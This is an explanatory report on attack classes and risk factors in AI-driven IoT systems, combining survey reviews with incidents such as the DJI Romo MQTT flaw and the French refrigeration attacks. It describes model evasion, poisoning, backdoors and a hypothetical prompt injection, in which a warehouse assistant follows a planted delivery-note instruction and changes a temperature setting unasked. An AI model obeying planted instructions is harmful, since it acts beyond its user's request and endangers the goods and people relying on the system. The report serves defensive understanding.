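# Adversarial Attacks and Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Driven Internet of Things Systems: The Main Risk Factors

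## What is an AI-driven IoT system, and where can it be attacked?

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of physical devices with sensors, software and a network connection, together with the gateways and cloud services that support them. The devices include thermostats, door locks, security cameras, electricity meters, heart monitors and factory controllers. Early IoT devices mostly collected measurements and passed them on. An AI-driven IoT system also uses a learned model, a program trained on data instead of written as a set of rules, to interpret data, detect attacks or choose actions. *Security and Privacy Challenges, Solutions, and Performance Evaluation in AIoT-Enabled Smart Societies* (Khan, Mazhar and colleagues, 2026) calls this combination the Artificial Intelligence of Things. *A Survey on Intelligent Internet of Things* (Aouedi, Vu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "Intelligent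 IoT" and finds machine learning at every stage from the device that produces the data to the person who uses it.

These systems have two kinds of security problem. Like any computer, a connected camera can have a weak password or a software bug. An attacker can also sometimes mislead the model inside it without breaking into anything. A risk factor is a condition that makes a successful attack of either kind more likely or more harmful.

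### One reading's journey

IoT systems have no single agreed architecture. *A Survey on Application Layer Protocols for IoT Networks* (2024) lists three-layer, service-oriented and five-layer designs as the most widely used, and the names of the layers vary between designs. But according to *Large-Scale (Semi-)Automated Security Assessment of Consumer IoT Devices* (2025), the various architectures share the same building blocks: the things themselves, the connections and gateways, the middleware, and the applications.

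A hypothetical refrigerated warehouse that stores vaccines at 2 to 8 °C illustrates the layers. It has sixty temperature probes, a camera over the loading door, a gateway in the plant room, a cloud account, and a chat assistant for the night manager. At 02:14, the probe on rack 12 measures 4.1 °C.

That measurement happens in the sensing layer, where the probe turns a voltage into a number. *Considerations for Managing Internet of Things (IoT) Cybersecurity and Privacy Risks* (Boeckl, Fagan and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes sensing from actuating, the ability to change something in the physical world. The compressor that cools the warehouse is an actuator. Models can run even at this level. The probe's small processor runs one that discards readings that look like electrical noise, and the camera runs a larger one that recognises people, forklifts and an open door.

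The network layer, here a short-range radio link, carries the reading to the gateway. Some systems use a model in this layer to decide how and when to transmit, but the warehouse does not. The gateway collects messages from all sixty probes and forwards them over the internet. It also runs an intrusion detection system (IDS), software that watches network traffic and raises alarms. This IDS uses a model that has learned that traffic on a normal night consists of short messages sent at regular intervals to one address.

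The gateway is a separate layer in some designs and part of the network in others. *Internet of Things* (2011) places an access gateway just above the sensors, then the internet, then the middleware and the applications.

Middleware is the software that interprets the devices' different message formats and lets higher-level functions run on top of them. *New Problems and Solutions in IoT Security and Privacy* (2019) notes that it can include cloud services, and the warehouse's middleware runs entirely in the cloud. It stores the 4.1 °C reading and passes it to a forecasting model, which predicts the temperature on each rack for the next two hours and recommends a compressor setting. The company trains this model across forty warehouses by federated learning, in which each site keeps its own data and sends only model updates to a server. This setup differs slightly from the usual one, which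 Khan and colleagues describe as making quick decisions close to the devices and doing the heavy work of storage and training in the cloud.

The application layer is at the top, and it is the part that people see. The night manager has a dashboard and an assistant built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions in ordinary language. The assistant reads sensor summaries, maintenance tickets and suppliers' delivery notes, and it can change settings. If it lowers the target temperature before a delivery, the command passes down through the middleware and the gateway to the compressor. In all, the warehouse has five models between the probe and the compressor's next instruction. Several of them take their input from a layer below, so a false number at rack 12 can pass up through the layers and lead to a wrong command.

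### Six classes of attack

Aouedi and colleagues write a predictive model as

y = f(x; θ)

where x is the input, y the prediction, f the model, and θ its parameters, the numbers that training has set. The formula is a convenient map, since an attacker can change or steal almost every part of it. The standard vocabulary comes from Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes. It covers attacks that exploit how models learn from data and leaves ordinary break-ins to older cybersecurity taxonomies. An account of AI-driven IoT needs both.

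Device compromise means gaining unauthorised access to a device, its gateway or its cloud account through an ordinary security flaw. Suppose the warehouse's gateway still has its factory password. An attacker who logs in with it doesn't need to know anything about f or θ. They can replace x so that the gateway reports 4.1 °C all night while the racks warm up, or bypass the models and send a command directly to the compressor.

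In evasion, the attacker changes x at run time so that a trained model misjudges it. The changed input is called an adversarial example. For instance, a printed pattern on a jacket might cause the camera's model to miss the person wearing it. An intruder could also try to evade the IDS by shaping stolen data into short, regular messages that resemble the probes' own. The attacker has less freedom here than with a picture, because the altered messages must still work as messages.

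Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker corrupts training data or model updates so that training produces a bad θ, and the model then behaves wrongly even on unaltered inputs. If one of the forty warehouses sends manipulated updates, the shared forecasting model may learn to treat a slow rise in temperature at weekends as harmless. A backdoor is a type of poisoning that leaves the model behaving normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. Vassilev and colleagues find that manipulation of model updates is most prevalent in federated learning and in supply chains, where a company takes a model or model code from someone else.

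Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour or parameters, either by querying the model or by reading it from a device. A thief could buy the same camera that the warehouse uses and read the model out of its memory. The copy has some commercial value, but it is more useful for testing adversarial examples without setting off alarms in the warehouse.

An inference attack uses a model's outputs to learn about its training data. (Engineers also use "inference" to mean running a trained model, which is unrelated.) The attacker may try to find out whether a particular record was in the training set (membership inference) or learn about the set as a whole (property inference). A competitor with access to the cloud forecaster might work out what share of the forty sites store vaccines. Inference attacks are more worrying when the records are medical, because knowing that a patient was in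 a study of a rare disease can reveal their diagnosis.

Prompt injection is specific to language models. The attacker places instructions in text that the model reads, so that it follows them instead of the user's. In the warehouse, the text could be a delivery note with an added instruction to raise the target temperature to 12 °C. When the night manager asks for a summary of the morning's deliveries, the assistant provides it but also changes the temperature setting, which the manager did not request.

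In practice, one compromise can enable several classes of attack. An attacker who uses a factory password to take control of the gateway can copy the IDS model stored on it (extraction), use that copy to design traffic that the IDS will pass (evasion), and corrupt the updates that the site sends to the shared model (poisoning).

### Repairing code and repairing a model

The factory password is a configuration flaw that a technician can fix in a minute. A bug in the gateway's software can also be fixed, but it takes longer. The maker corrects the code and ships an update, which protects every gateway that installs it against that particular attack. With IoT devices, however, the maker may no longer exist or the update may never arrive.

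The camera misses a person in a patterned jacket because of the combined effect of a very large number of model parameters, not a faulty line of code. The same parameters work well on ordinary pictures. The company can retrain the model on correctly labelled pictures of such jackets, which is called adversarial training. Vassilev and colleagues rate it among the most promising defences against evasion. They also report that it takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on normal inputs. Training against one set of patterns does not guarantee that the model will handle others.

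Other defences have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that Tramèr and colleagues later defeated thirteen defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they target. Part of the problem is that widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs, whereas cryptographers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions. Defenders of learning algorithms mostly adopt what appears to work and have to revise it when somebody finds a better attack.

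Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but a language model receives both through the same channel, so that fix does not work. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume injection is possible in any system that reads untrusted text, and limit what a successful attack can do. For the warehouse, the most useful measure may be a simple rule in the compressor's controller that rejects any target outside 2 to 8 °C. This rule would block the 12 °C command whatever the assistant had read, but it would not protect against a false reading, which can cause the same damage with a setting within that range.

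Errors in a learned model can't be traced to a faulty line of code, so researchers have turned to explainable AI (XAI), methods that show why a model gave an output. SHAP and LIME are attribution methods, which score how much each input feature, such as the temperature on rack 12 or the size of a message, contributed to the output. SHAP calculates the score by averaging a feature's effect over combinations of features, and LIME by fitting a simple model around one input.

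### What an attacker knows and can reach

Experiments on attacks begin by assuming how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its architecture, parameters and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. Researchers use the white-box case to study the worst an attacker could do, while the black-box case is closer to the position of most outsiders.

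White-box and black-box attacks differ less in practice than their names suggest. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods can typically evade a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model and use full knowledge of it to design adversarial examples, which often work on the real target too. IoT makes this easier still, because anyone can buy a security camera with the model on it and take it apart, whereas a bank's fraud model stays on the bank's servers.

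An attacker's access to a system is separate from their knowledge of it. A visitor who closes a hand around the probe on rack 12 controls x completely but may not know that a model exists. In an experiment that Vassilev and colleagues describe, Sharif and colleagues misled face recognition systems with printed eyeglass frames. They had to control what the camera saw, but they didn't have to touch the camera.

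An attacker with physical access to a device has more ways to attack the system. *A survey of security and privacy issues in the Internet of Things* (2019) lists capturing sensor nodes and inserting fake ones among the attacks on the lowest layer. An attacker may also be able to extract the model from a captured device, even if its memory is locked. Batina and colleagues recovered simple neural networks from the electromagnetic signals the hardware gave off while running them.

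Attacks can also come over the network. Someone on the warehouse's own network can watch messages, and can forge them if the probes do not authenticate what they send. An attacker elsewhere on the internet might reach only the cloud service's query interface and whatever documents the assistant reads, but that is enough for extraction, inference attacks and prompt injection.

It is unclear how often real attackers use these methods. Apruzzese and colleagues studied 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and showed no sign of using the mathematical optimisation that most research focuses on. This is limited evidence, since it comes from one detector and concerns phishing rather than IoT. Still, it is a reason to treat white-box results as a measure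 of how fragile a model is, and not as an estimate of how often it will be attacked that way.

### Why a warehouse is harder to defend than a data centre

A data centre has locked doors, ample power, and staff who can inspect and update any machine in it. Boeckl and colleagues compare IoT devices with conventional computers in general. They find that many IoT devices act on the physical world, that owners often cannot access, manage or monitor them in the usual ways, and that their built-in security features may be weaker or missing.

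Sensors have limited processing power, memory and energy, which significantly affects their security, according to *Cyberscurity Threats and Defense Mechanisms in IoT network* (2026). A battery-powered probe, for example, may not have room for a detector that checks its inputs. Models also have to be shrunk to fit, usually by quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. A model with a million parameters takes up 4 megabytes at the customary 32 bits each and 1 megabyte at 8 bits. Vassilev and colleagues warn that the smaller version has the original's weaknesses and some new ones, because rounding errors can amplify the effect of a manipulated input. They cite work showing that an attacker can prepare a language model that appears harmless at full precision but becomes harmful once somebody quantises it. A safety test on the full-size model can therefore miss problems in the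 version on the device. Some attacks could also drain a small battery by using inputs that make a model do far more computation than usual.

Devices also stay in place for a long time. If the probes remain on the racks for twelve years and their maker stops issuing updates after five, then for the other seven years a flaw that could in principle have been patched is as permanent as a weakness in a model. NIST (2026) has revised its guidance, *Foundational Cybersecurity Activities for IoT Product Manufacturers*, to cover whole products instead of single devices and to add detail on what makers should tell customers about maintenance, support and end of life. This guidance helps more with the next generation of probes than with those already on the racks.

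Nobody is near rack 12 for most of the night, so a person who opens the probe's casing can take their time. The probes, the camera and the compressor come from several companies, and each has its own software and update process. Boeckl and colleagues note that owners may have to do by hand, for large numbers of devices, tasks they could automate on office computers. Manufacturers and other third parties may also keep remote access. If the compressor's maker can log in to diagnose a fault, the warehouse's security depends on how well that company guards its passwords.

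AI-driven IoT systems can also act on the physical world. Boeckl and colleagues list actuators that include heating coils, door locks, robotic arms and devices that deliver electric shocks to the heart. They observe that safety and reliability requirements can conflict with normal security practice. An administrator who suspects tampering with an office laptop can disconnect it and investigate in the morning. But in the warehouse, disconnecting the compressor's controller at 02:14 could spoil the vaccines before anyone has established whether there was an attack.

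## Which risk factors do recent surveys name, and how do they arrive at them?

Claims that a particular attack or weakness is a major risk to AI-driven IoT systems usually come from surveys of the research literature. How far readers can rely on such a claim depends on how the survey's papers were found and what counted as a risk.

Four surveys from 2025 and 2026 cover the subject broadly. *Risk Assessment and Risk Management Challenges in Intelligent IoT-Based Smart City Infrastructures* (Alessa, Alduwayl and Rahman, 2026) reviews methods that cities could use to assess and manage risk. Khan and colleagues look at homes, hospitals, farms, transport and several other settings, which they group as "smart societies". *A Review of Resilient IoT Systems* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, classifies whatever can disrupt an IoT system, from attackers to flat batteries. *Securing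 the future* (2025) is mainly about using AI to defend devices that act with little human supervision.

### What earlier surveys classified

The surveys of 2023 and 2024 focused more narrowly on attacks on the learned models themselves. In *Better Safe Than Never*, Alkadi, Al-Ahmadi and Ismail (2023) sorted attackers by their capabilities, knowledge and goals. An attacker who can interfere with training might add false records, change the labels on real ones, alter the records themselves or tamper with the learning algorithm. An attacker who arrives after training can only evade or probe the model. The goal might be to lower the model's confidence, cause any mistake, or cause a particular one, such as reading a "stop" sign as a "go" sign. The survey also described the variety and number of IoT devices and their tight limits on power and cost, but it did so in a general introduction to IoT,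 before discussing attacks.

*A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks* (Khazane et al., 2024) focuses on security software for intrusion detection, malware detection and device identification, in which a model works out which device it is dealing with. Of the 20 studies in its table, 13 concern intrusion detection. Two of those 13 tested their attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, so they reveal little about network traffic.

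Harbi, Medani and colleagues (2024), in *Roadmap of Adversarial Machine Learning in Internet of Things-Enabled Security Systems*, tabulated 16 studies and defined seven types of attack: poisoning, backdoors, evasion, impersonation and three ways of recovering information about the training data. They also counted the techniques that researchers used. The most common, appearing in ten of the 16 studies, was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every input feature a small step in the direction that most increases the model's error.

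The broad surveys of 2025 and 2026 added many risks that these three had left out or treated as background, including lost packets, worn-out sensors, conflicting regulations, unclear responsibility within a city government, and failures that spread from one public service to another. They are also somewhat less precise. Alkadi and colleagues distinguished four ways of interfering with training, whereas Alessa and colleagues list "data poisoning" as a single item, separate from "adversarial machine learning", even though the first is a form of the second.

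Specialised reviews have continued to appear alongside the broad ones. *A Review of Adversarial Example Detection in IoT Sensor Networks* (2026) distinguishes ordinary device security from attacks on a model's inputs, a distinction that is easy to miss in a long list of risks.

### How the recent surveys chose their papers

Alessa and colleagues describe a systematic review, which follows a fixed search and selection procedure. They searched seven databases for work published between 2020 and 2026 and found 465 records. After removing 105 duplicates, they screened 360 titles and abstracts and read 60 papers in full. They give the number of these papers included in the review as 43 in the text but 45 in the summary table.

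The survey's procedure admits only peer-reviewed articles and conference papers, but its reference list of exactly 43 entries includes ISO and NIST standards, reports by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and a guideline on how to report systematic reviews. Nine of the 32 works in its main comparison are standards or agency documents. The comparison also wrongly describes a European security standard for consumer devices as a document about digital twins, which are virtual copies of physical systems. These problems don't make the list of risks wrong, but a reader can't trace it back to a known set of screened papers, and the figure of "43 studies" shows little about how well supported each risk is. For example, the survey cites three works for the six risks it places in the AI layer, and one of them is an article on the ethics of AI.

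Khan and colleagues searched five digital libraries for peer-reviewed work from 2020 to 2025 and kept 147 studies, using a seven-question checklist to judge quality. They identified ten challenges: leaks of private data, authentication and access control, incompatible devices, limited resources, dependence on the cloud, scalability, regulatory compliance, a growing attack surface (the places an attacker can target), users' worries about surveillance, and data integrity.

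The search terms probably influenced that list. They included "privacy", "authentication", "access control", "scalability" and "compliance", and five of the ten challenges repeat one or more of these words. The published core terms did not include "adversarial", "poisoning" or "language model". The search terms also covered solutions, including "blockchain" and "federated learning", and one question on the quality checklist concerned the use or evaluation of techniques like these, so it is no surprise that the survey finds both prominent. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed standards, preprints and industry white papers, and that they did not measure how consistently different reviewers would have selected the same studies.

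*Securing the future* is a narrative review, in which the authors choose the papers they consider relevant. They searched four databases for papers from 2020 to 2025 but do not report how many they found, rejected or kept. If a threat is missing from such a review, readers cannot tell whether the authors looked for it. *A Review of Resilient IoT Systems* covers more than 40 studies from 2022 to 2025, and its main result is a classification.

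Agreement among these surveys is weaker evidence than it appears. Alessa and colleagues, Khan and colleagues, and *Securing the future* all drew on IEEE Xplore, SpringerLink and the ACM Digital Library for largely the same years. If all three name data poisoning, they may be repeating claims from the same papers.

### What they name

Alessa and colleagues group risks into five layers: devices, networks, data processing and AI, applications, and governance. *A Review of Resilient IoT Systems* also uses layers but starts from "stressors", anything that makes a system less reliable. Five of its stressors are deliberate: poisoning, evasion, model extraction and inversion, forged signals, and denial of service (flooding a device or gateway with more traffic than it can handle). Another five arise without an attacker: lost packets, radio interference, low energy, ageing hardware, and data that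 change over time. The review also considers combinations, such as an attack during a network fault. *Securing the future* emphasises varied devices, limited resources, data leakage, attacks that use AI, and flaws that attackers find before the maker does.

The table compares the four surveys on the six attack classes and six conditions that they commonly cite. A dash means that the survey's discussion omits the item. For *A Review of Resilient IoT Systems*, it means that the survey's classification of stressors omits the item.

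| | Alessa and colleagues | Khan and colleagues | *A Review of Resilient IoT Systems* | *Securing the future* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack class** | | | | |
| Device compromise | Tampering, firmware flaws | Spoofing, unauthorised control | Tampering, forged signals | Firmware tampering, botnets |
| Evasion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model extraction | – | – | Yes | – |
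| Inference attack | Model inversion | – | Model inversion | – |
| Prompt injection | – | – | – | – |
| **Condition** | | | | |
| Weak authentication | Yes | Yes | Authentication only as a defence | Yes |
| Missing updates | – | – | – | Yes |
| Limited resources | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mixed devices | Yes | Yes | In passing | Yes |
| Changing data | Yes | Sensor drift, in passing | Yes | In passing |
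| Opaque models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four surveys name device compromise, evasion and poisoning, and all four mention limited resources, mixed devices and opaque models. Only *Securing the future* treats missing updates as a risk. It reports that most autonomous IoT devices cannot safely receive updates over the air, and that the variety of manufacturers slows the distribution of fixes. The other three surveys' omission of this risk is odd, given how long IoT devices stay in use.

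Model inversion, which appears twice in the table, is an inference attack that reconstructs features of the training data from a model's outputs. Khan and colleagues discuss privacy at length, but they mostly mean the interception or misuse of data, not leakage through a model's outputs.

None of the four surveys lists prompt injection. *Securing the future* comes closest with "deepfake command injection", which it names as an AI-powered attack but does not explain. The wider security field does know about prompt injection, which Vassilev and colleagues treat as an established class of attack in their 2025 NIST taxonomy. The surveys probably omit it because they collect research on sensors, networks and classifiers, most of it from before language models began to control devices. The rules for choosing papers also favour older topics, because peer review takes time and Khan and colleagues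 excluded everything that had not been through it, including white papers. None of these lists would lead a manager checking the warehouse to ask what the assistant does with a supplier's delivery note.

### Threats, weaknesses and conditions under one word

The surveys use "risk" and "challenge" to mean threats, weaknesses, conditions, and consequences. A threat is something an attacker might do, such as poisoning a training set. A weakness is a specific flaw an attacker can use, such as a factory password. A condition is a general feature of the system or its surroundings, such as a shortage of memory. A consequence is the resulting harm, such as a hospital losing its patient monitors. By these definitions, a risk factor is a weakness or condition that makes a threat more likely or more harmful, so a threat is not itself a risk factor.

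Alessa and colleagues put threats, conditions and consequences in the same classification. Their AI layer contains threats such as adversarial machine learning, data poisoning and model inversion. It also contains a condition, "concept drift", which is a change over time in the patterns that a model has learned and can occur without an attacker. Biased decisions, a consequence, are in the same layer. Their application layer consists mainly of consequences, such as disruption to transport and energy. The ten challenges of Khan and colleagues are just as varied. Regulatory compliance is a legal duty, cloud dependency is a design choice, and authentication is a protection whose absence is the problem.

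Suppose the warehouse's gateway has a factory password and five-year-old software, and an intruder logs in and switches off the temperature alarms. That one incident could fall under five entries in the lists: weak authentication, missing updates, device compromise, a larger attack surface and disruption of service. Adding up these entries would count the same loss five times. Ranking them would not make sense either, because the password is part of the cause and the disruption is part of the result.

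Surveys have no shared vocabulary for naming risk factors. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) points out that conventional software has widely used schemes for naming flaws and scoring their severity, whereas the several schemes for AI are incomplete or inconsistent. It adds that a list of vulnerabilities does not explain how attackers exploit them. For example, "limited resources" covers processors too weak to encrypt messages, memories too small for a detector and batteries that are easy to drain. These problems cause harm in different ways and need different remedies, even though they share one row in the table.

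### What a mention measures

In its simplest quantitative form, a risk is an expected loss:

expected yearly loss = (successful attacks per year) × (average loss per attack)

An attack's expected loss depends on how often it succeeds and how much damage it does, not on how many papers discuss it. Suppose, with invented figures, that intruders use the factory password on the warehouse's gateway once in 20 years and spoil £400,000 of vaccines. The expected loss is £20,000 a year. If somebody fools the camera with a printed pattern once in 200 years and steals £40,000 of stock, the expected loss is £200 a year. A survey might still find thirty papers about printed patterns and three about factory passwords, because a new way of fooling a camera is a publishable result and an unchanged password usually isn't.

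To show that a condition is a risk factor, researchers would have to compare systems that have it with similar systems that do not. The simplest measure is a ratio:

relative risk = P(successful attack | condition present) / P(successful attack | condition absent)

Alessa and colleagues, Khan and colleagues, and *Securing the future* argue from mechanisms. None of them gives a ratio, such as 3 for factory passwords, which would mean that gateways with them suffer successful attacks three times as often as similar gateways without them. The argument for weak passwords is direct enough that few people would ask for more evidence, but the argument for opaque models is less direct. *Securing the future* argues that operators cannot trust or check decisions they do not understand. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that attackers succeed more often against opaque models than against transparent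 ones.

The same three surveys do not rank their risks. *A Review of Resilient IoT Systems* comes closer to a ranking with a chart that scores each stressor's effect on each layer from 0 to 3. Packet loss and energy shortage score highest for devices and networks, while poisoning and evasion matter more for models and applications. The discussion of the chart cites no incident counts or losses to support the scores, so they are best read as the authors' judgement. The scores also cover only impact, not how often each stressor occurs.

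The review also reports simulations on ToN-IoT, a public dataset for IoT security research. Poisoning the training data by randomly changing 20 per cent of the labels reduced a model's accuracy by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Evasion, using small changes to the inputs made with a multi-step variant of FGSM, reduced accuracy from 99.96 per cent to 0.6 per cent. An unranked list of risks would hide this difference. The review rightly calls the poisoning result a lower bound, since an attacker who chose which labels to change could do more damage. Experiments of this kind measure how much an attack harms a model, but not how many attackers try it or how much harm the resulting errors would do to a hospital or a factory.

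*Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT* (2026), a systematic review of 50 papers, finds that gradient-based methods such as FGSM are still the most common, and attributes this to their simplicity and reproducibility. About half of the studies test white-box attacks, as did eight of the 16 in the table that Harbi and colleagues compiled two years earlier, so researchers' habits seem to have changed little. Simplicity and reproducibility are sensible reasons for choosing an experiment, but an attacker may prefer a stolen password because it takes less effort.

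Alessa and colleagues give another reason not to assume that the attacks mentioned most often are the ones that happen most often. In the literature they reviewed, adversarial machine learning, poisoning and drift receive little attention and sometimes none. If mentions measured risk, this would suggest that attacks on models are a minor problem, but Alessa and colleagues conclude the opposite and call for more research on them. Either reading may be right, and counting papers doesn't show which.

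### Do any of the surveys use incident data?

*CORTEX* (2025), a framework for scoring the risks of AI systems in general, lists more than 120 vulnerabilities in 29 groups but scores only those for which its creators had data on actual incidents. The others remain on the list because they may become important.

Of the four IoT surveys, the one by Alessa and colleagues comes closest to using incident data. It describes a 2018 ransomware attack on Atlanta that took more than a third of the city's software applications wholly or partly offline, including some that the police and courts relied on. It also mentions the 2024 theft of customer data from Transport for London, an attack that disabled a controller at a Pennsylvania water facility, and a 2025 attack that led St Paul, Minnesota, to shut down its information systems. The case studies in *Securing the future* mostly describe possible attacks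 and the defences that various industries use, and they give no counts of incidents. The figures that Khan and colleagues compile, such as detection accuracy and delay, measure how well defences perform.

Alessa and colleagues chose their four incidents as illustrations, so the sample can't be used to estimate rates or rank risks. They do not describe any of the four as an attack on a learned model, but such attacks can go unnoticed. A city notices when its court software stops working, whereas evading a camera's model may leave no trace except the absence of an alarm. Records of ordinary attacks are also poor. Alessa and colleagues report that risk models are hard to test without standardised data on incidents and losses, and that privacy rules and proprietary systems make cities' information especially hard to share.

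## How do ordinary security flaws in devices and clouds expose the AI?

On 5 November 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and other agencies warned that attackers were reaching industrial refrigeration systems over the internet and altering their settings. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks* lists the agencies' advice, which includes taking controllers off the public internet, changing default passwords, installing updates and replacing devices that are no longer supported. This advice applies equally to systems with and without AI, because an AI model depends on the same gateway, sensors and cloud account as the rest of the system.

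### From a flaw to the model

The maker sets the same default password on every unit, so anyone who has read the manual may know it. In November 2023, hackers got into Unitronics controllers at US water facilities and put political messages on their screens. Many of the controllers still had default passwords, according to Outlook India's *Shahid Kaveh*.

In the vaccine warehouse, a default password on the gateway would let an intruder send false sensor data to the cloud. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major French Supermarket Chains Hit by Cyber-Attack* reports that researchers at Claroty, an industrial security company, demonstrated a similar attack in August 2026, in which a compromised Danfoss refrigeration controller could stop the cooling while falsifying the temperature readings. The warehouse's forecasting model would be working correctly on false numbers, so retraining it would not help.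 A separate thermometer that doesn't report through the gateway would help.

An exposed service is a program that accepts connections from the whole internet, such as the web page a technician uses to adjust a freezer. Attackers find these services with search engines for connected equipment. In Tom's Guide's *Après la cyberattaque des supermarchés, les experts craignent le pire*, Muhammad Yahya Patel of the security company Huntress says an attacker can start by searching for a type of equipment instead of choosing a victim. If the exposed service also gives access to stored files, the intruder can copy the AI model, which is quicker than reconstructing it through thousands of queries. Encrypting the file gives limited protection when the device also holds the key, as it usually must to run the model.

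Missing updates can make even a good password useless. CVE-2026-25085, a flaw in the login check of Copeland's XWEB PRO refrigeration controllers, lets a user bypass the password prompt. Help Net Security's *Hackers abuse refrigeration controllers to send spam and route proxy traffic* (2026) reports that the security company SecurityScorecard believes attackers most likely used the flaw to turn some of these controllers into relays for spam and other traffic. One controller in Trinidad and Tobago connected to 10,643 different hosts in 17 hours. SecurityScorecard's overall confidence is low to medium, and of the nine addresses sending mail, it confirmed only three as XWEB controllers.

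The company also points out that such a controller is a small Linux computer that no security team watches. An IDS would watch the warehouse's gateway, but it would run on the gateway itself, so an intruder with administrator rights could stop it. The intruder could also leave the IDS running until it is retrained on recent traffic, which would then include the intruder's own messages as examples of a normal night.

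Cloud permissions are weak when an account can do more than its job requires. Each warehouse gateway needs an account that can download the latest forecasting model. If the same account can also upload one, an attacker who steals the key from one gateway can replace the model at all forty sites. If gateways checked a digital signature on each model file before installing it, they would block a file swapped in storage, but not one altered before the company signed it.

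### The DJI Romo vacuums

Weak cloud permissions caused the best-known consumer case of 2026. In February, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wrote an app to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. When the app connected to DJI's servers, roughly 7,000 vacuums responded to him as their operator. The original account is The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor, this man remotely accessed thousands of them*. Fortune (2026) adds that the vacuums were in 24 countries and that Azdoufal used a security token meant to prove that he owned his one vacuum.

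Azdoufal could see floor plans, live camera feeds and microphone audio. TechSpot, which also counts other DJI products, puts the number of devices above 10,000. These figures describe the access the servers would have allowed, and Azdoufal tested much less. He told The Verge that he had tried the live video with a friend. In another test, which Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* describes, he used a 14-digit serial number to find a Verge journalist's vacuum. He could tell it was cleaning the living room with its battery at 80 per cent, and he produced an accurate map of the house from another country.

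The vacuums communicate with DJI's cloud through MQTT, a messaging protocol popular in IoT because it works on small processors and poor connections. Devices that use it exchange messages through a central server, the broker, rather than directly with each other. Each device publishes messages under a topic, a label such as "warehouse/rack12/temperature", and the broker sends a copy to every client subscribed to that topic. A client can also subscribe with a wildcard, a symbol that stands for any value in part of the label, so the warehouse's dashboard could follow all sixty racks with one subscription.

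A broker therefore has to check both who a client is (authentication) and which topics that client may use (authorisation). DJI's broker authenticated clients but had no access controls on individual topics, as DroneXL (2026) explains, so any client with a valid token could subscribe to wildcard topics and read the traffic of other people's vacuums.

DJI said that its communications were encrypted, according to TechSpot, which is compatible with what Azdoufal saw. Encryption in transit protects a message between the vacuum and the broker, and between the broker and the recipient, but the broker decrypts it in between. Somebody listening on the owner's Wi-Fi would have seen only scrambled data, while Azdoufal received a readable copy because the broker treated him as a legitimate recipient. End-to-end encryption, with keys held only by the vacuum and its owner's phone, would have kept the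 contents from both Azdoufal and DJI, which may need some of them to run its service.

Azdoufal didn't have to fool or copy any model. The vacuum's software interprets sensor readings to produce a floor plan, and the broker sent him the finished plan. The danger would be greater if the warehouse's broker had the same flaw for publishing as well as subscribing. An attacker with one probe's credentials could then send false temperatures in the name of every other probe, leaving the forecasting model with no genuine readings to compare them with.

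### The refrigeration attacks

On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, attackers compromised refrigeration controllers at about 700 French retail sites. They changed the defrost settings to high temperatures, which spoiled large amounts of food and started at least 15 fires. The victims also included small butchers' shops, an abattoir and food factories. The figures come from CERT-FR's official report of 9 November, *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026).

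The damage varied widely. The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail* describes a manager in Normandy who found his freezers heating at 40 °C and threw away €3,000 of food. Infosecurity Magazine cites French television reports that two supermarkets in Haguenau, in Alsace, lost €270,000 of stock between them. Early warning may explain some of the difference. Outlook India reports that the attackers disabled automated alerts, but a monitoring team alerted the manager in Normandy that morning.

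Press and official accounts differ on how the attackers got in. Help Net Security's *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets* (2026) attributes the break-ins to remotely exploitable flaws in management pages that were open to the internet. Vincent Strubel, who heads the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, told a Senate committee that the attackers had not used the published Danfoss flaws. Tom's Guide quotes him blaming basic failings, mainly direct exposure to the internet and weak passwords. Both accounts involve internet exposure, so taking the controllers off the public internet would have blocked either route.

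The security company IPinfo had scanned the internet on 6 and 7 October, days before the attack. *Piratage des réfrigérateurs de supermarchés français*, on the French site Developpez, reports that the scan found 1,331 publicly reachable Danfoss dashboards in France, more than in the other 72 countries and territories combined. About 85 per cent ran software with known flaws, including 527 older controllers that Danfoss no longer supported. Only 195 had every known fix. The proportion with known flaws was almost the same abroad, at 84 per cent, so France stood out for the number of systems it had online rather than for poor updating.

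The surveys of risk factors lack evidence like this count, but the count still doesn't give a relative risk for missing updates. That would require matching the compromised controllers with the scan to find how many of the 195 fully updated ones the attackers also got into. Dividing 700 by 1,331 wouldn't work either, because the attackers also hit Copeland and Dixell equipment.

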